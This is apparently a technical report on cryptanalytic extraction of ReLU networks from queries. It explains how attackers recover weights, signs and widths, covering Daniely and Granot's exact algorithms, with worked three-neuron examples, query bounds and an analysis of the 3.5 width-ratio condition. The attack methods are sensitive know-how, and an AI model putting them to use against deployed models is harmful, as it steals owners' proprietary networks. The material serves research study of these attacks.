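Milli and colleagues assume that the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent. Their search for hyperplanes doesn't use this assumption, but their method for recovering the signs does. It solves $2d_1$ linear equations, one for each of $d_1$ inputs from a single region and one for the negative of each. Without biases, negating an input negates every pre-activation, so the equations split into two blocks with the same $d_1\times d_1$ matrix, the product of the recovered weights and the chosen inputs. If $d_1>d_0$, this matrix has rank at most $d_0$, so it has no inverse and the equations don't determine the signs.

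The algorithm needs on the order of $d_1\log d_1$ gradients. An attacker who sees only ordinary outputs can estimate each gradient from differences between outputs, but this multiplies the number of queries by about $d_0$. Jagielski and colleagues avoid most of these extra queries by using only slopes along the line to search for kinks, then measuring the gradient's other coordinates only at the kinks. This takes on the order of $d_1\log d_1+d_0d_1$ queries.

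They made the attack practical but kept the restriction on width, because their sign step works only when the network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs. They tested networks with 16 to 512 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On the digits, their copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, the copies disagreed with the original on two images on average. The attack used about twelve queries per parameter at every size.

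Copies of wider networks had more errors, because one wrong weight also makes that neuron's bias wrong. In the worst case, a copy of a 128-neuron network agreed with the original on only 80% of labels. Jagielski and colleagues then kept the recovered weights fixed and trained a correction to the biases together with a new output layer, which raised agreement to 99.75%. With this correction, copies of 512-neuron digit-classification networks agreed with the originals on 99.31% of labels.

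### Why wrong signs do not matter here

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, removed the restriction on width by not recovering the signs at all. (Their "three-layer" network has two hidden layers, but they treat one hidden layer first.)

The identity $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, which hides a neuron's sign from second differences, also makes a wrong sign easy to correct. Suppose the attacker has every hyperplane and every outgoing weight right but has chosen the wrong sign for the neurons in some set $C$. The difference between the true network and the attacker's is then

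$$\sum_{j\in C}v_j\bigl(\sigma(z_j)-\sigma(-z_j)\bigr)=\sum_{j\in C}v_j\,(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The right-hand side is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. However many signs are wrong, the total error is an affine function with $d_0+1$ unknown numbers. The attacker subtracts the guessed neurons from the network's output and finds these numbers with $d_0+1$ queries around any point away from the kinks. With one hidden layer, an attacker who only wants to reproduce the network's function therefore doesn't need the 2020 attack's search through $2^{d_1}$ combinations of signs.

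The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find every kink on the first axis.
2. At each kink, measure the affine function that the network computes on either side and subtract one from the other. The difference is the neuron's pre-activation times its outgoing weight, up to sign.
3. Check whether the slope rises or falls at the kink. A rise means that the outgoing weight is positive, and a fall that it is negative. The neuron's own sign doesn't affect this test, since $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$ both bend upwards.
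4. Fit the affine remainder.

In step 3, the attacker needs only the sign of the outgoing weight because they can multiply the incoming weights and bias by its absolute value, leaving $v_j=\pm1$.

Daniely and Granot prove that this method reconstructs a network of any finite width exactly, with $O(d_1\log(1/\delta)+d_1d_0)$ queries. Here $\delta$ measures how far the network is from a degenerate case, and is unrelated to the $\delta$ in $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functional equivalence. The first term counts the queries used to find the kinks, and the second counts those used to measure the hyperplanes. Since the network has $d_1(d_0+2)$ parameters and each query returns one number, the second term is about as small as it can be.

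### An example with three neurons and two inputs

Take

$$M(x)=\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)-\sigma(2x_1-x_2+1)+\sigma(-x_1+3x_2+2).$$

Three weight vectors in two dimensions can't be linearly independent, so the sign steps of Milli and Jagielski don't apply to this network. An attacker who doesn't know that it has three neurons starts by querying along the $x_1$ axis.

| Part of the $x_1$ axis | Output on the axis | Affine function around the axis |
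|---|---|---|
| $x_1<-\tfrac12$ | $2-x_1$ | $-x_1+3x_2+2$ |
| $-\tfrac12<x_1<1$ | $1-3x_1$ | $-3x_1+4x_2+1$ |
| $1<x_1<2$ | $-2x_1$ | $-2x_1+5x_2$ |
| $x_1>2$ | $-x_1-2$ | $-x_1+2x_2-2$ |

Neighbouring pieces meet at $-\tfrac12$, $1$ and $2$, so there are three kinks and three neurons.

The search has to compare constants as well as slopes because the first and last pieces both have slope $-1$. Suppose the attacker starts with the interval from $-10$ to $16$, whose midpoint is $3$. The slopes at $-10$ and $3$ are equal, so an attacker who compared only slopes would conclude that no kinks lie between them and miss all three. The constants at these points are $2$ and $-2$, so the points are on different pieces.

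Subtracting each affine function from the next one to its right gives the hyperplanes.

| Kink | Difference, right minus left | Slope on the axis | Recovered term | True term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\tfrac12$ | $-2x_1+x_2-1$ | falls from $-1$ to $-3$ | $-\sigma(-2x_1+x_2-1)$ | $-\sigma(2x_1-x_2+1)$ |
| $1$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ | rises from $-3$ to $-2$ | $\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)$ | $\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)$ |
| $2$ | $x_1-3x_2-2$ | rises from $-2$ to $-1$ | $\sigma(x_1-3x_2-2)$ | $\sigma(-x_1+3x_2+2)$ |

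Two of the three neurons have the wrong sign, and the attacker doesn't know which. To fit the remainder, the attacker can use the origin, where all three recovered terms are zero and stay zero for small steps. The network's outputs at $(0,0)$, $(0.1,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$ are $1$, $0.7$ and $1.4$, so the remainder is $-3x_1+4x_2+1$. The complete reconstruction is

$$\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)-\sigma(-2x_1+x_2-1)+\sigma(x_1-3x_2-2)-3x_1+4x_2+1.$$

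At $(-2,1)$, for example, the original gives $0-0+7=7$, and the reconstruction gives $0-4+0+11=7$.

The two functions are equal everywhere, but the attacker hasn't fully recovered the parameters. Two neurons in the reconstruction are flipped, and it has a direct linear connection from input to output that the original lacks. Writing the affine term $\ell$ as $\sigma(\ell)-\sigma(-\ell)$ turns the reconstruction into an ordinary network with one hidden layer, but of width $d_1+2$.

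The remainder does contain information about the signs, because it is the sum of the flipped neurons' contributions. Of the eight sets of flipped neurons in this example, only one produces $-3x_1+4x_2+1$. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the attacker can find the right set by solving linear equations. With more neurons than inputs, this becomes a subset-sum problem, and trying every subset takes $2^{d_1}$ attempts again. So the identity doesn't solve sign recovery, but an attacker who only wants to reproduce a network with one hidden layer doesn't need the signs. In a network with two hidden layers, the attacker needs the first layer's true signs, because that layer's outputs are the second layer's inputs.

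### How far a network is from a coincidence

The same three-neuron network gives a quite different result along the $x_2$ axis:

$$M(0,t)=\sigma(t-1)-\sigma(1-t)+\sigma(3t+2)=t-1+\sigma(3t+2).$$

The first two neurons both have kinks at $t=1$, which cancel. An attacker searching this axis would find one kink, at $-\tfrac23$, and conclude that the network had one neuron.

Changing the first neuron's bias from $-1$ to $-1.01$ separates the kinks. The output is then $4t+1$ just before $t=1$, has slope 3 from $1$ to $1.01$, and is $4t+0.99$ afterwards. The attacker can now find both neurons, but has to notice a change over a stretch of 0.01. General position is therefore a matter of degree, and Daniely and Granot measure it with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer is $\delta$-regular if it meets all of these conditions:

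| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| All kinks on every coordinate axis are between $\delta$ and $1/\delta$ from the origin | Limits the range of the search |
| Every straight piece on an axis is at least $\delta$ long | Tells the attacker when to stop halving |
| No two pieces on an axis follow the same affine function | Shows which half contains a kink |
| The grid points that the search visits are at least $\delta^2$ from any kink | Makes the slopes measured there correct |
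| No other hyperplane comes within $\delta$ of a kink on an axis | Isolates one neuron while the attacker measures its hyperplane |
| Each hyperplane belongs to one neuron, and the sine of the angle between any two is at least $\delta$ | Keeps neurons distinguishable |
| Every component of a hyperplane's unit normal vector is at least $\delta$ in size | Makes every neuron cross every axis |

The three-neuron network is not $\delta$-regular for any $\delta$ because of its behaviour on the $x_2$ axis. The attack still worked because it searched only the $x_1$ axis. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that some of their conditions overlap and that randomising the queries might make others unnecessary. They kept all the conditions to make the proofs easier to follow.

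Two lemmas support their description of these conditions as mild. The first is that the networks that are not $\delta$-regular for any $\delta>0$ form a set of measure zero. A network is in this set only if its weights satisfy an exact equation, such as $b_1/w_{11}=b_2/w_{21}$, which happens with probability 0 when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

The second lemma gives a value for $\delta$. Take any network whose weights are at most $W$ in size, and add to each weight an independent random number between $-2^{-d_0}$ and $2^{-d_0}$. With probability at least $1-2^{-d_0}$, the new network is $\delta$-regular with

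$$\delta=\frac{1}{10\,(W+1)^2\,d_1^2\,d_0^{3/2}\,2^{2d_0}}.$$

The number of queries depends on $\log(1/\delta)$, which grows about linearly with $d_0$, so the attack takes polynomial time. An attacker can't add noise to somebody else's weights, but the lemma shows that although hard networks exist, almost every network close to one is easy.

However, it is easy only with exact arithmetic. For a network with 784 inputs, 128 neurons and weights of at most 1, the formula gives a $\delta$ of about $10^{-482}$, far below the smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number, which is about $10^{-324}$. Daniely and Granot describe their work as mostly theoretical and note that rounding may affect the reconstruction when $\delta$ is very small. Carlini and colleagues did recover a trained 784-128-1 network in 64-bit arithmetic, so trained networks can be much further from a coincidence than the lemma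 guarantees.

The attacker also has to choose $\delta$ to run the algorithm. If it is too large, the search may miss a short piece or a distant kink and return too small a width. The theorem therefore assumes a known lower bound on $\delta$ instead of a known width. An attacker can compare the reconstruction with the network on new inputs, which will reveal a missing neuron unless that neuron hardly affects the output on those inputs.

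Daniely and Granot argue that trained networks are very likely to be in general position because training starts from random weights. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and they exclude pruned networks, whose owners have set some weights to exactly zero to save memory or computation. The formula for $t_j$ implies that if pruning removes $w_{j1}$, neuron $j$ never reaches its kink on the first axis (unless its bias is also zero), and the attacker doesn't count it. This failure comes from searching along an axis, since a random line, as in the two earlier attacks, would still cross the neuron's hyperplane. Changing the line doesn't help if pruning leaves two neurons with the same hyperplane.

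### Without general position

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, make no assumption about coincidences and show what this costs. Their example of a hard network has one input and three neurons:

$$F(x)=\sigma(x-a)+\sigma(x-a-s)-\sigma(2x-2a-s).$$

This function is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a+s$, where it rises to $s/2$ and falls back to zero. Unless the attacker queries inside the bump, every output and slope is zero, so halving the interval doesn't help. Finding the bump takes on the order of $1/s$ queries, and $s$ can be arbitrarily small, so no algorithm can recover every network exactly within a fixed number of queries.

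This is consistent with Daniely and Granot's theorem, which requires only $\log(1/\delta)$ work per neuron, because $\delta$-regularity excludes the bump, whose two sides follow the same affine function. If the owner changes the weights even slightly, the function to the right of the bump is usually no longer exactly zero. An attacker with exact arithmetic can detect the difference from far away and start halving the search interval. With rounded outputs, a small enough difference disappears, and the attacker must again look for the bump point by point.

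Chen, Klivans and Meka therefore aim for a good approximation instead of an exact copy. They require the mean squared error to be at most $\varepsilon$ for inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Ignoring a narrow bump then adds little to the error, less than $10^{-10}$ if $s=0.001$.

The algorithm cuts a random line into short, equal intervals and measures the gradient and the constant term at each midpoint. It subtracts these measurements in pairs, and each difference is a candidate neuron. If a kink is well separated from the others, one candidate is exactly the neuron that produces it. If several kinks are very close together, their neurons probably have nearly the same hyperplane, and the paper proves that two neurons or a single affine function can replace such a cluster with little error. Finally, the algorithm queries the network at random inputs and uses linear regression to choose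 the candidates' outgoing weights.

With $m$ intervals there are up to $m(m-1)$ candidates, so the original width can't be inferred from the size of the resulting network. Daniely and Granot make this objection to approximate methods in general. The attacker also needs at least an upper bound on the width, because the length of the intervals depends on it.

| Result | Width it can handle | Use of the width | What the attacker gets | Queries |
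|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | $d_1\le d_0$ | Sets the search range and the number of kinks | The exact function | $O(d_1\log d_1)$ gradients |
| Jagielski and colleagues | $d_1<d_0$ | Sets the search range | Weights, up to rounding and occasional errors | $O(d_1\log d_1+d_0d_1)$ |
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | Any | Sets the interval length | An approximation for normally distributed inputs | Polynomial in $d_0$, $d_1$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the weights |
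| Daniely and Granot | Any | None, but needs $\delta$ | The exact function and the width | $O(d_1\log(1/\delta)+d_1d_0)$ |

Some recent attacks on larger systems still assume the width is known. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers the function of a one-layer transformer that contains a ReLU layer of known width $m$. The recovered layer can have up to $2m+2$ neurons, because the method writes each ReLU as $(z+|z|)/2$. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, and the linear parts together take two more.

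*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) also has a target width $m$, but finds the hyperplanes by training. A network of width $m$ trained from random weights often misses some hyperplanes, so the attack first trains a network of width $2m$, then merges and prunes neurons until $m$ remain.

### When inputs cannot be negative

Daniely and Granot also prove a version for attackers who can send only non-negative inputs. They need it for networks with two hidden layers, whose second layer receives only non-negative ReLU outputs. With this restriction, a hyperplane may miss the positive half of the first axis, so the attacker searches the positive half of every axis. This raises the number of queries to $O(d_0d_1\log(1/\delta)+d_1d_0)$. The attacker may find the same neuron up to $d_0$ times and has to merge the duplicates.

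A neuron has no kink on any positive half-axis if all its weights have the same sign as its bias, because its pre-activation then never reaches zero for non-negative inputs. The neuron is always on or always off on these inputs, so its contribution is affine and the last step of the algorithm absorbs it. The attacker doesn't count the neuron, but the reconstruction is still exact for every input the attacker can send.

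With this restriction, the coincidence in the three-neuron example makes the attack fail. The second neuron's hyperplane, $2x_1-x_2+1=0$, meets the positive half-axes only at $(0,1)$, where its kink cancels the first neuron's. The attacker finds the first neuron on the $x_1$ axis but never finds the second. Because the second neuron switches on and off within the allowed inputs, no affine remainder can correct for its absence.

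## The second-layer dimension condition in networks with two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot proved that a polynomial-time attack can also recover a network with two hidden layers exactly, although it must determine the first layer's signs. Their proof requires the output to change whenever any first-layer neuron changes, and they show that this is very likely if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Random networks usually meet this requirement with a much narrower second layer, and attackers have recovered at least one network that probably doesn't meet it.

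The network computes

$$M(x)=u^{\mathsf T}\,\sigma\bigl(V\,\sigma(Wx+b)+c\bigr),$$

where $W$ and $b$ belong to the first hidden layer and $V$ and $c$ to the second. As before, rescaling makes every entry of $u$ either $1$ or $-1$. It helps to write $y=\sigma(Wx+b)$ for the first layer's output and $F(y)=u^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Vy+c)$ for everything after it.

### What Theorem 3 assumes

Theorem 3 in Daniely and Granot's paper gives an algorithm that reconstructs $M$ exactly, using time and queries polynomial in $d_0$, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The attacker doesn't know $d_1$ or $d_2$. The theorem has three conditions:

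1. The network is $\delta$-regular, meaning that it is measurably far from any coincidence. With two hidden layers, $F$ must also be regular on its own, and each flat piece of a second-layer neuron's critical set must belong to a single on/off pattern of the first layer.
2. The first layer is no wider than the input, so $d_1\le d_0$. The proof uses this to give $W$ a right inverse.
3. $F$ has non-zero partial derivatives everywhere on the positive orthant. In other words, at every $y$ with no negative entries, a small change in any single $y_i$ changes $F$.

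The second condition is easy to meet, because a random $W$ with $d_1\le d_0$ has a right inverse with probability 1 (Lemma 3). The right inverse fails to exist only if some row lies in the span of the earlier rows, which has dimension less than $d_0$. The requirement on $d_2$ comes from the third condition.

Some restriction on the network is unavoidable because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every network with two hidden layers, even if it can choose its inputs.

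### Collecting the hyperplanes

A small network with two inputs shows the four stages of the algorithm. Its first layer has the pre-activations

$$z_1=x_1+x_2-1,\qquad z_2=x_1-x_2+2,$$

and its output, with $y_i=\sigma(z_i)$, is

$$M=\sigma(y_1+2y_2-9)-\sigma(21-2y_1-y_2).$$

In the first stage, the attacker finds every kink on the first coordinate axis and measures the hyperplane through it, as in the attack on one hidden layer. Along this axis the output is $-21$ for $x_1\le -2$, $x_1-19$ for $-2\le x_1\le 1$, $3x_1-21$ for $1\le x_1\le 2$, $6x_1-27$ for $2\le x_1\le 7$, and $3x_1-6$ for $x_1\ge 7$. Subtracting the affine functions on either side of each kink gives four hyperplanes.

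| Kink at $x_1=$ | Hyperplane | Layer (unknown to the attacker) |
|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | $x_1-x_2+2=0$ | First |
| $1$ | $x_1+x_2-1=0$ | First |
| $2$ | $3x_1-x_2-6=0$ | Second |
| $7$ | $3x_1+x_2-21=0$ | Second |

A first-layer neuron has one kink on the axis. A second-layer neuron can have up to $d_1+1$ kinks, because its pre-activation has up to $d_1+1$ linear pieces along the axis and can cross zero once on each. The list therefore has at most $d_1+d_2(d_1+1)$ entries.

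This stage already uses the condition on derivatives. When an input crosses the hyperplane of first-layer neuron $j$, the gradient of $M$ jumps by

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,w_j.$$

If the derivative is zero at the point where the axis meets the hyperplane, there is no kink and the attacker never learns that the neuron exists. In the example, the derivative with respect to $y_1$ is 2 at $x_1=1$, so there is a kink and the attacker sees the first neuron's hyperplane there.

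### Keeping the first layer's hyperplanes

The second stage, Algorithm 7, separates the two layers. A first-layer neuron's critical set is a single hyperplane across the whole input space. A second-layer neuron's critical set bends wherever it meets a first-layer hyperplane, because the first-layer neuron switches on or off there, which changes the second-layer neuron's input. The attacker can therefore extend each hyperplane in the list past every other one and check whether the network still has a kink along the extension.

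The hyperplane $3x_1-x_2-6=0$, which the attacker found at $(2,0)$, meets $x_1-x_2+2=0$ at $(4,6)$. Further along $3x_1-x_2-6=0$, at $(5,9)$, the second first-layer neuron is off and the output is $x_1+x_2-10$ in every direction. The output has no kink there, so this hyperplane belongs to the second layer.

The hyperplane $x_1+x_2-1=0$, found at $(1,0)$, passes its three tests. The points $(-2,3)$, $(3,-2)$ and $(12,-11)$ each lie on it, past one of the other hyperplanes. The derivative with respect to $y_1$ is nonzero at all three points (2, 3 and 1, respectively), so there is a kink at each.

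The attacker doesn't yet know which hyperplanes in the list belong to the first layer, so they have to test each candidate past every other hyperplane. Crossing a second-layer hyperplane doesn't bend anything, so those tests are uninformative. The attacker can reject a candidate if even one kink is missing.

A test point could also land too close to an unrelated kink. To avoid this, the algorithm moves more than $R$ past the hyperplane, draws a random point from a normal distribution within the candidate hyperplane, and checks for a kink within a tiny radius $\delta'$ of that point. With suitable values of $R$ and $\delta'$, Algorithm 7 sorts the entire list correctly with probability at least $1-2^{-d_0}$. The formula for $\delta'$ contains $d_1+d_2$, so the attacker needs an upper bound on the number of neurons, though not the widths themselves.

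Lemma 8 proves the other half of the argument, that a first-layer hyperplane has a kink at every point. The proof uses a direction that changes only one first-layer neuron, which requires the rows of $W$ to be linearly independent. The condition on derivatives then implies that the output changes along this direction.

Pruning can make this stage fail. Suppose it removes all but one of a second-layer neuron's incoming weights. The neuron then computes $\sigma(vy_i+c)$, and if $v$ and $c$ have opposite signs, its critical set is the hyperplane $z_i=-c/v$. This hyperplane never bends, so Algorithm 7 would assign the neuron to the first layer. An early version of the paper explicitly required all second-layer weights to be non-zero.

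### Settling the signs and inverting the layer

The attacker now knows the first layer's hyperplanes, but not which side of each one activates its neuron. The third stage uses the same sign test as the attack on one hidden layer, stepping both ways along a direction that changes $z_j$ and no other first-layer pre-activation. The condition on derivatives guarantees that $M$ changes on the active side, even with a second layer in between.

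For the first neuron in the example, the direction is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which raises $z_1$ and does not change $z_2$. The output is $-18$ at $(1,0)$, rises to $-17.8$ after a step of $0.1$ forwards, and stays at $-18$ after a step of $0.1$ backwards, so the neuron is active on the side where $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1.

Once the signs are right, the attacker can feed the second layer any non-negative vector they like. To present $y$, they solve $Wx+b=y$ and query the network at $x$. In the example the solution is

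$$x_1=\frac{y_1+y_2-1}{2},\qquad x_2=\frac{y_1-y_2+3}{2}.$$

The remaining network has one hidden layer and non-negative inputs, and in the fourth stage the attacker applies the algorithm for that case. Wrong signs are harmless at this stage because no later layer depends on them.

| Stage | Use of $\delta$-regularity | Use of $d_1\le d_0$ | Use of non-zero derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect hyperplanes | Separates the kinks and bounds the search | None | Gives every first-layer neuron a kink on the axis |
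| Keep the first layer's | Makes second-layer hyperplanes bend | Proof of Lemma 8 | Gives first-layer hyperplanes a kink at every point |
| Settle the signs | Keeps other kinks away from the test | Provides a direction that changes one neuron | Makes the output respond on the active side |
| Recover the second layer | Applies to $F$ as a network of its own | Provides an input for every $y$ | None |

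### Where the output stops responding

The derivative of $F$ with respect to $y_i$ is the sum of $u_kV_{ki}$ over the second-layer neurons $k$ that are active at $y$. If the weights come from a continuous distribution and at least one neuron is active, this sum is nonzero with probability 1. The condition therefore fails only where every second-layer neuron is inactive. The set of such $y$ can be called a silent region, because $F$ is zero there and small changes in $y$ have no effect.

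Deleting the second of the example's two second-layer neurons creates a silent region. The output is then

$$M=\sigma(y_1+2y_2-9),$$

which is zero throughout the triangle $y_1+2y_2<9$. At $(1,0)$, where $y=(0,3)$, the sign test gives an output of 0 before the step, 0 after a step forwards and 0 after a step backwards. The attacker learns nothing about the sign.

Daniely and Granot describe the failure at this step, but it starts earlier. Along the first axis, the smaller network's output is 0 up to $x_1=2$ and $3x_1-6$ afterwards. Both first-layer kinks, at $-2$ and $1$, are missing from this output, so the attacker finds only the second-layer neuron. Even if a first-layer neuron does have a visible kink on the axis, one of Algorithm 7's test points may fall in the region where the output is 0. The kink is missing there, so the algorithm wrongly discards the neuron before the sign test.

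### Where the ratio of 3.5 comes from

Lemma 4 states that if $d_2\ge 3.5\,d_1$, a random second layer meets the condition on derivatives with probability tending to 1 as $d_1$ grows. The proof bounds the probability that a silent region exists.

As $y$ varies over $\mathbb{R}^{d_1}$, the vector of second-layer pre-activations, $Vy+c$, forms a flat surface of dimension at most $d_1$ in $\mathbb{R}^{d_2}$. That space has $2^{d_2}$ orthants, one for each pattern of signs, and a silent region exists if the surface intersects the orthant where every sign is negative. Daniely and Granot assume that the rows of $V$, each with its bias, are independent and that flipping the signs of a whole row doesn't change its distribution. The surface is then equally likely to intersect each orthant, so the chance of a silent region is the expected number of orthants it intersects, divided by $2^{d_2}$.

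To bound that number, they use the VC dimension, which measures how many sign patterns a family of functions can produce. It is at most $d_1+1$ for this surface, and a standard result called the Sauer–Shelah lemma then limits the number of patterns to $(e\,d_2/d_1)^{d_1+1}$. This gives

$$\Pr(\text{silent region})\le\frac{(e\,d_2/d_1)^{d_1+1}}{2^{d_2}}.$$

Writing $r$ for the ratio $d_2/d_1$ turns the right-hand side into

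$$e\,r\left(\frac{e\,r}{2^{r}}\right)^{d_1}.$$

The bound shrinks as $d_1$ grows only if $e\,r$ is less than $2^r$. For $r=3.5$, $e\,r$ is 9.51 and $2^r$ is 11.31, so the bound is $9.51\times0.841^{d_1}$ and tends to zero. For $r=3$, the values are 8.15 and 8, and the bound grows without limit. An early version of the paper gave 3 as a sufficient ratio, which this argument doesn't support. The two quantities are equal at $r\approx3.05$, so 3.5 is a convenient choice above that value, not a point at which the network's behavior changes.

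The bound is also weak for narrow layers. With $d_1=10$ and $d_2=35$ it is 1.68, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. When $d_2=3.5d_1$, the bound first falls below 1 at $d_1=14$ and reaches 0.0016 at $d_1=50$.

### The exact probability for random weights

The abstract makes a broader claim than Lemma 4, namely that the algorithm can learn most networks with fewer first-layer neurons than inputs and more second-layer than first-layer neurons. That would put the required ratio of second-layer to first-layer neurons just above 1. The following calculation, which is this report's and not Daniely and Granot's, shows that the abstract's claim holds for wide random layers.

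The second layer receives only non-negative $y$, so a silent region matters only if it contains a non-negative point. The $d_2$ hyperplanes where a second-layer pre-activation is zero and the $d_1$ coordinate hyperplanes $y_i=0$ together divide $\mathbb{R}^{d_1}$ into regions, each with its own pattern of $n=d_1+d_2$ signs. The attack has a problem if some region has a plus for every coordinate and a minus for every second-layer neuron.

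A classical formula gives the number of regions that $n$ hyperplanes in general position create in $d_1$ dimensions:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d_1}\binom{n}{i}.$$

Suppose that the second layer's weights and biases are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative at any given size. Flipping all the signs in one neuron's row, including the bias, swaps that neuron's sign in every pattern. Flipping a column of $V$ is the same as reflecting the space in $y_i=0$, and swaps the sign of that coordinate. Neither flip changes the distribution of the weights, so all $2^n$ patterns have the same chance of occurring. Their chances must add up to the number of regions, and therefore

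$$\Pr(\text{silent region})=\frac{1}{2^{\,d_1+d_2}}\sum_{i=0}^{d_1}\binom{d_1+d_2}{i}=\Pr\bigl(\text{Binomial}(d_1+d_2,\tfrac12)\le d_1\bigr).$$

This is the chance of getting at most $d_1$ heads in $d_1+d_2$ tosses of a fair coin.

The method comes from Wendel, who used it to find the probability that random points on a sphere all lie in one hemisphere. *From bocce to positivity* (2014) explains how he matched sign patterns to regions. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) writes his result as a binomial probability, which gives the formula above for $d_1+d_2+1$ points in $d_1+1$ dimensions. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (2008) also makes the comparison with coin tosses.

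The smaller example network, with $d_1=2$ and $d_2=1$, provides a check on the formula. Its only second-layer neuron computes $v_1y_1+v_2y_2+c$ before the ReLU. This is positive for all positive $y$ only if $v_1$, $v_2$ and $c$ are all positive, which has probability 1/8. The probability of a silent region is therefore 7/8, which matches the formula.

The probabilities for $d_1=10$ are as follows. Those in the middle column are based on an exact count of the regions but, like the proof of Lemma 4, leave out the restriction to non-negative $y$.

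| $d_2$ | Silent region anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^{10}$ | Silent region among non-negative $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.049 |
| 35 | 0.0083 | 0.00012 |

The table shows the reasons for the gap between 1 and 3.5. The expected number of heads, $(d_1+d_2)/2$, exceeds $d_1$ when $d_2 > d_1$, so the true threshold for wide layers is $d_2/d_1 = 1$. Allowing negative $y$ removes the $d_1$ coordinate hyperplanes from the count and raises the threshold to 2. The Sauer–Shelah estimate raises it to 3.05, and Daniely and Granot then chose 3.5.

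The change around the threshold is steeper for wider layers. At a ratio of 1.5, the chance of a silent region is 0.21 when $d_1=10$ and about 0.001 when $d_1=100$. At equal widths, the chance is always a little over one half.

A network that narrows after its first layer falls below the threshold. With 128 neurons in the first layer and 64 in the second, a random network has a silent region with probability above 0.99999. The second layer would need 448 neurons to reach the ratio in Lemma 4. Together with the condition $d_1\le d_0$, the lemma therefore suits networks with a narrow first layer between a wide input and a wide second layer, which is an unusual shape for a classifier.

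These probabilities assume random weights, but training makes the weights depend on each other and may push many of them in the same direction. The width $d_2$ alone is then a poor guide to whether a silent region exists. For example, if every second-layer bias is negative, the point $y=0$ is silent however large $d_2$ is, while a single second-layer neuron with a positive bias and no negative weights rules out a silent region even if $d_2=1$. The network's owner can check exactly whether a silent region exists by solving a linear program that searches for a non-negative $y$ with $Vy+c<0$.

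### Whether an attack needs the condition

The condition covers every non-negative $y$, while a sign test needs the output to respond at only one point on each first-layer hyperplane.

At a critical point of neuron $j$, the gradient jumps by $\partial F/\partial y_j$ times $w_j$, and the same derivative determines how much the output moves in the sign test. So if the attacker found the point by its kink, the derivative there isn't zero and the sign test will work. In the smaller example network, the test fails at $(1,0)$, where there is also no kink. At $(3,-2)$, on the same hyperplane, the neuron has a visible kink. The output there is 5, a step of $0.1$ forwards gives 5.1, and a step backwards gives 5, which shows the sign.

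Carlini and colleagues test signs this way, using one critical point per neuron that their search has already found. To separate the layers, they measure the perpendicular direction at many critical points and keep the directions that appear more than once. A first-layer neuron gives the same direction at all its critical points, whereas a second-layer neuron usually gives a different one whenever the first layer's on/off pattern changes. Two visible kinks per first-layer neuron are therefore enough, and the method doesn't need a kink at every point of a hyperplane.

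Carlini and colleagues recovered an 80-40-20-1 network almost exactly, even though its second layer is half as wide as its first. If its weights were random and symmetric, it would have a silent region with probability 0.997. They offer no guarantee, and one success doesn't prove that narrowing networks are always recoverable, but it is strong evidence that the condition is needed only for the proof, not for recovery itself.

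Random weights also show why silence is rarely a problem in practice. At any fixed $y$, each second-layer neuron is inactive with probability 1/2, so all of them are inactive with probability $2^{-d_2}$. With $d_1=10$ and $d_2=5$, 94% of networks have a silent region, but a given point is silent in only 3% of networks. With $d_2=20$, a given point is silent in about one network in a million. An attacker who misses a neuron on one search line will probably see it on another.

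Every search misses a first-layer neuron only if all second-layer neurons are inactive along its entire hyperplane, the case Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar identified. Since $d_1\le d_0$, the other first-layer outputs can take any non-negative values on that hyperplane. The neuron is therefore invisible only if every second-layer bias and every weight from the other $d_1-1$ neurons is negative. This condition fixes $d_1d_2$ signs, so each neuron is invisible with probability $2^{-d_1d_2}$. With $d_1=10$ and $d_2=5$, the chance that any of the ten neurons is invisible is less than $10^{-14}$.

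The weaker requirement lacks a theorem as complete as Daniely and Granot's. A neuron's kink can be visible but too far away, or confined to too small an area, to find with a reasonable number of search lines. Daniely and Granot's stronger condition rules this out because searching a single line along the first axis is enough to find every neuron.

Sign tests need more than one point if the attacker can't change one neuron at a time, because other neurons then change as well and any single comparison may mislead. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a method that works from labels needs 100 critical points per neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 in later layers.

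The condition also arises only because ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs. A Leaky ReLU neuron passes on a fraction of its input even when it is inactive, so with random weights the derivative of $F$ is non-zero with probability 1 at any width. Biswas and colleagues describe a related effect in their method, where a hidden neuron that is inactive at all the relevant points contributes a column of zeros to the equations for the next layer. On all four architectures they compared, their attack accepted more weight directions with Leaky ReLU than with ReLU (5, 6, 87 and 308 more). However, the networks also differed in their trained weights, and Biswas and colleagues don't claim that inactivity caused the difference.

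### Depth and exact outputs

Daniely and Granot say that networks with one or two hidden layers are too shallow for practical use. They believe that similar results are possible for deeper networks with fewer assumptions, but their method doesn't extend directly. In an attack on a third hidden layer, the second layer's signs would matter. The attacker can present only non-negative vectors to the second layer, but changing one second-layer neuron alone might require a vector with a negative entry.

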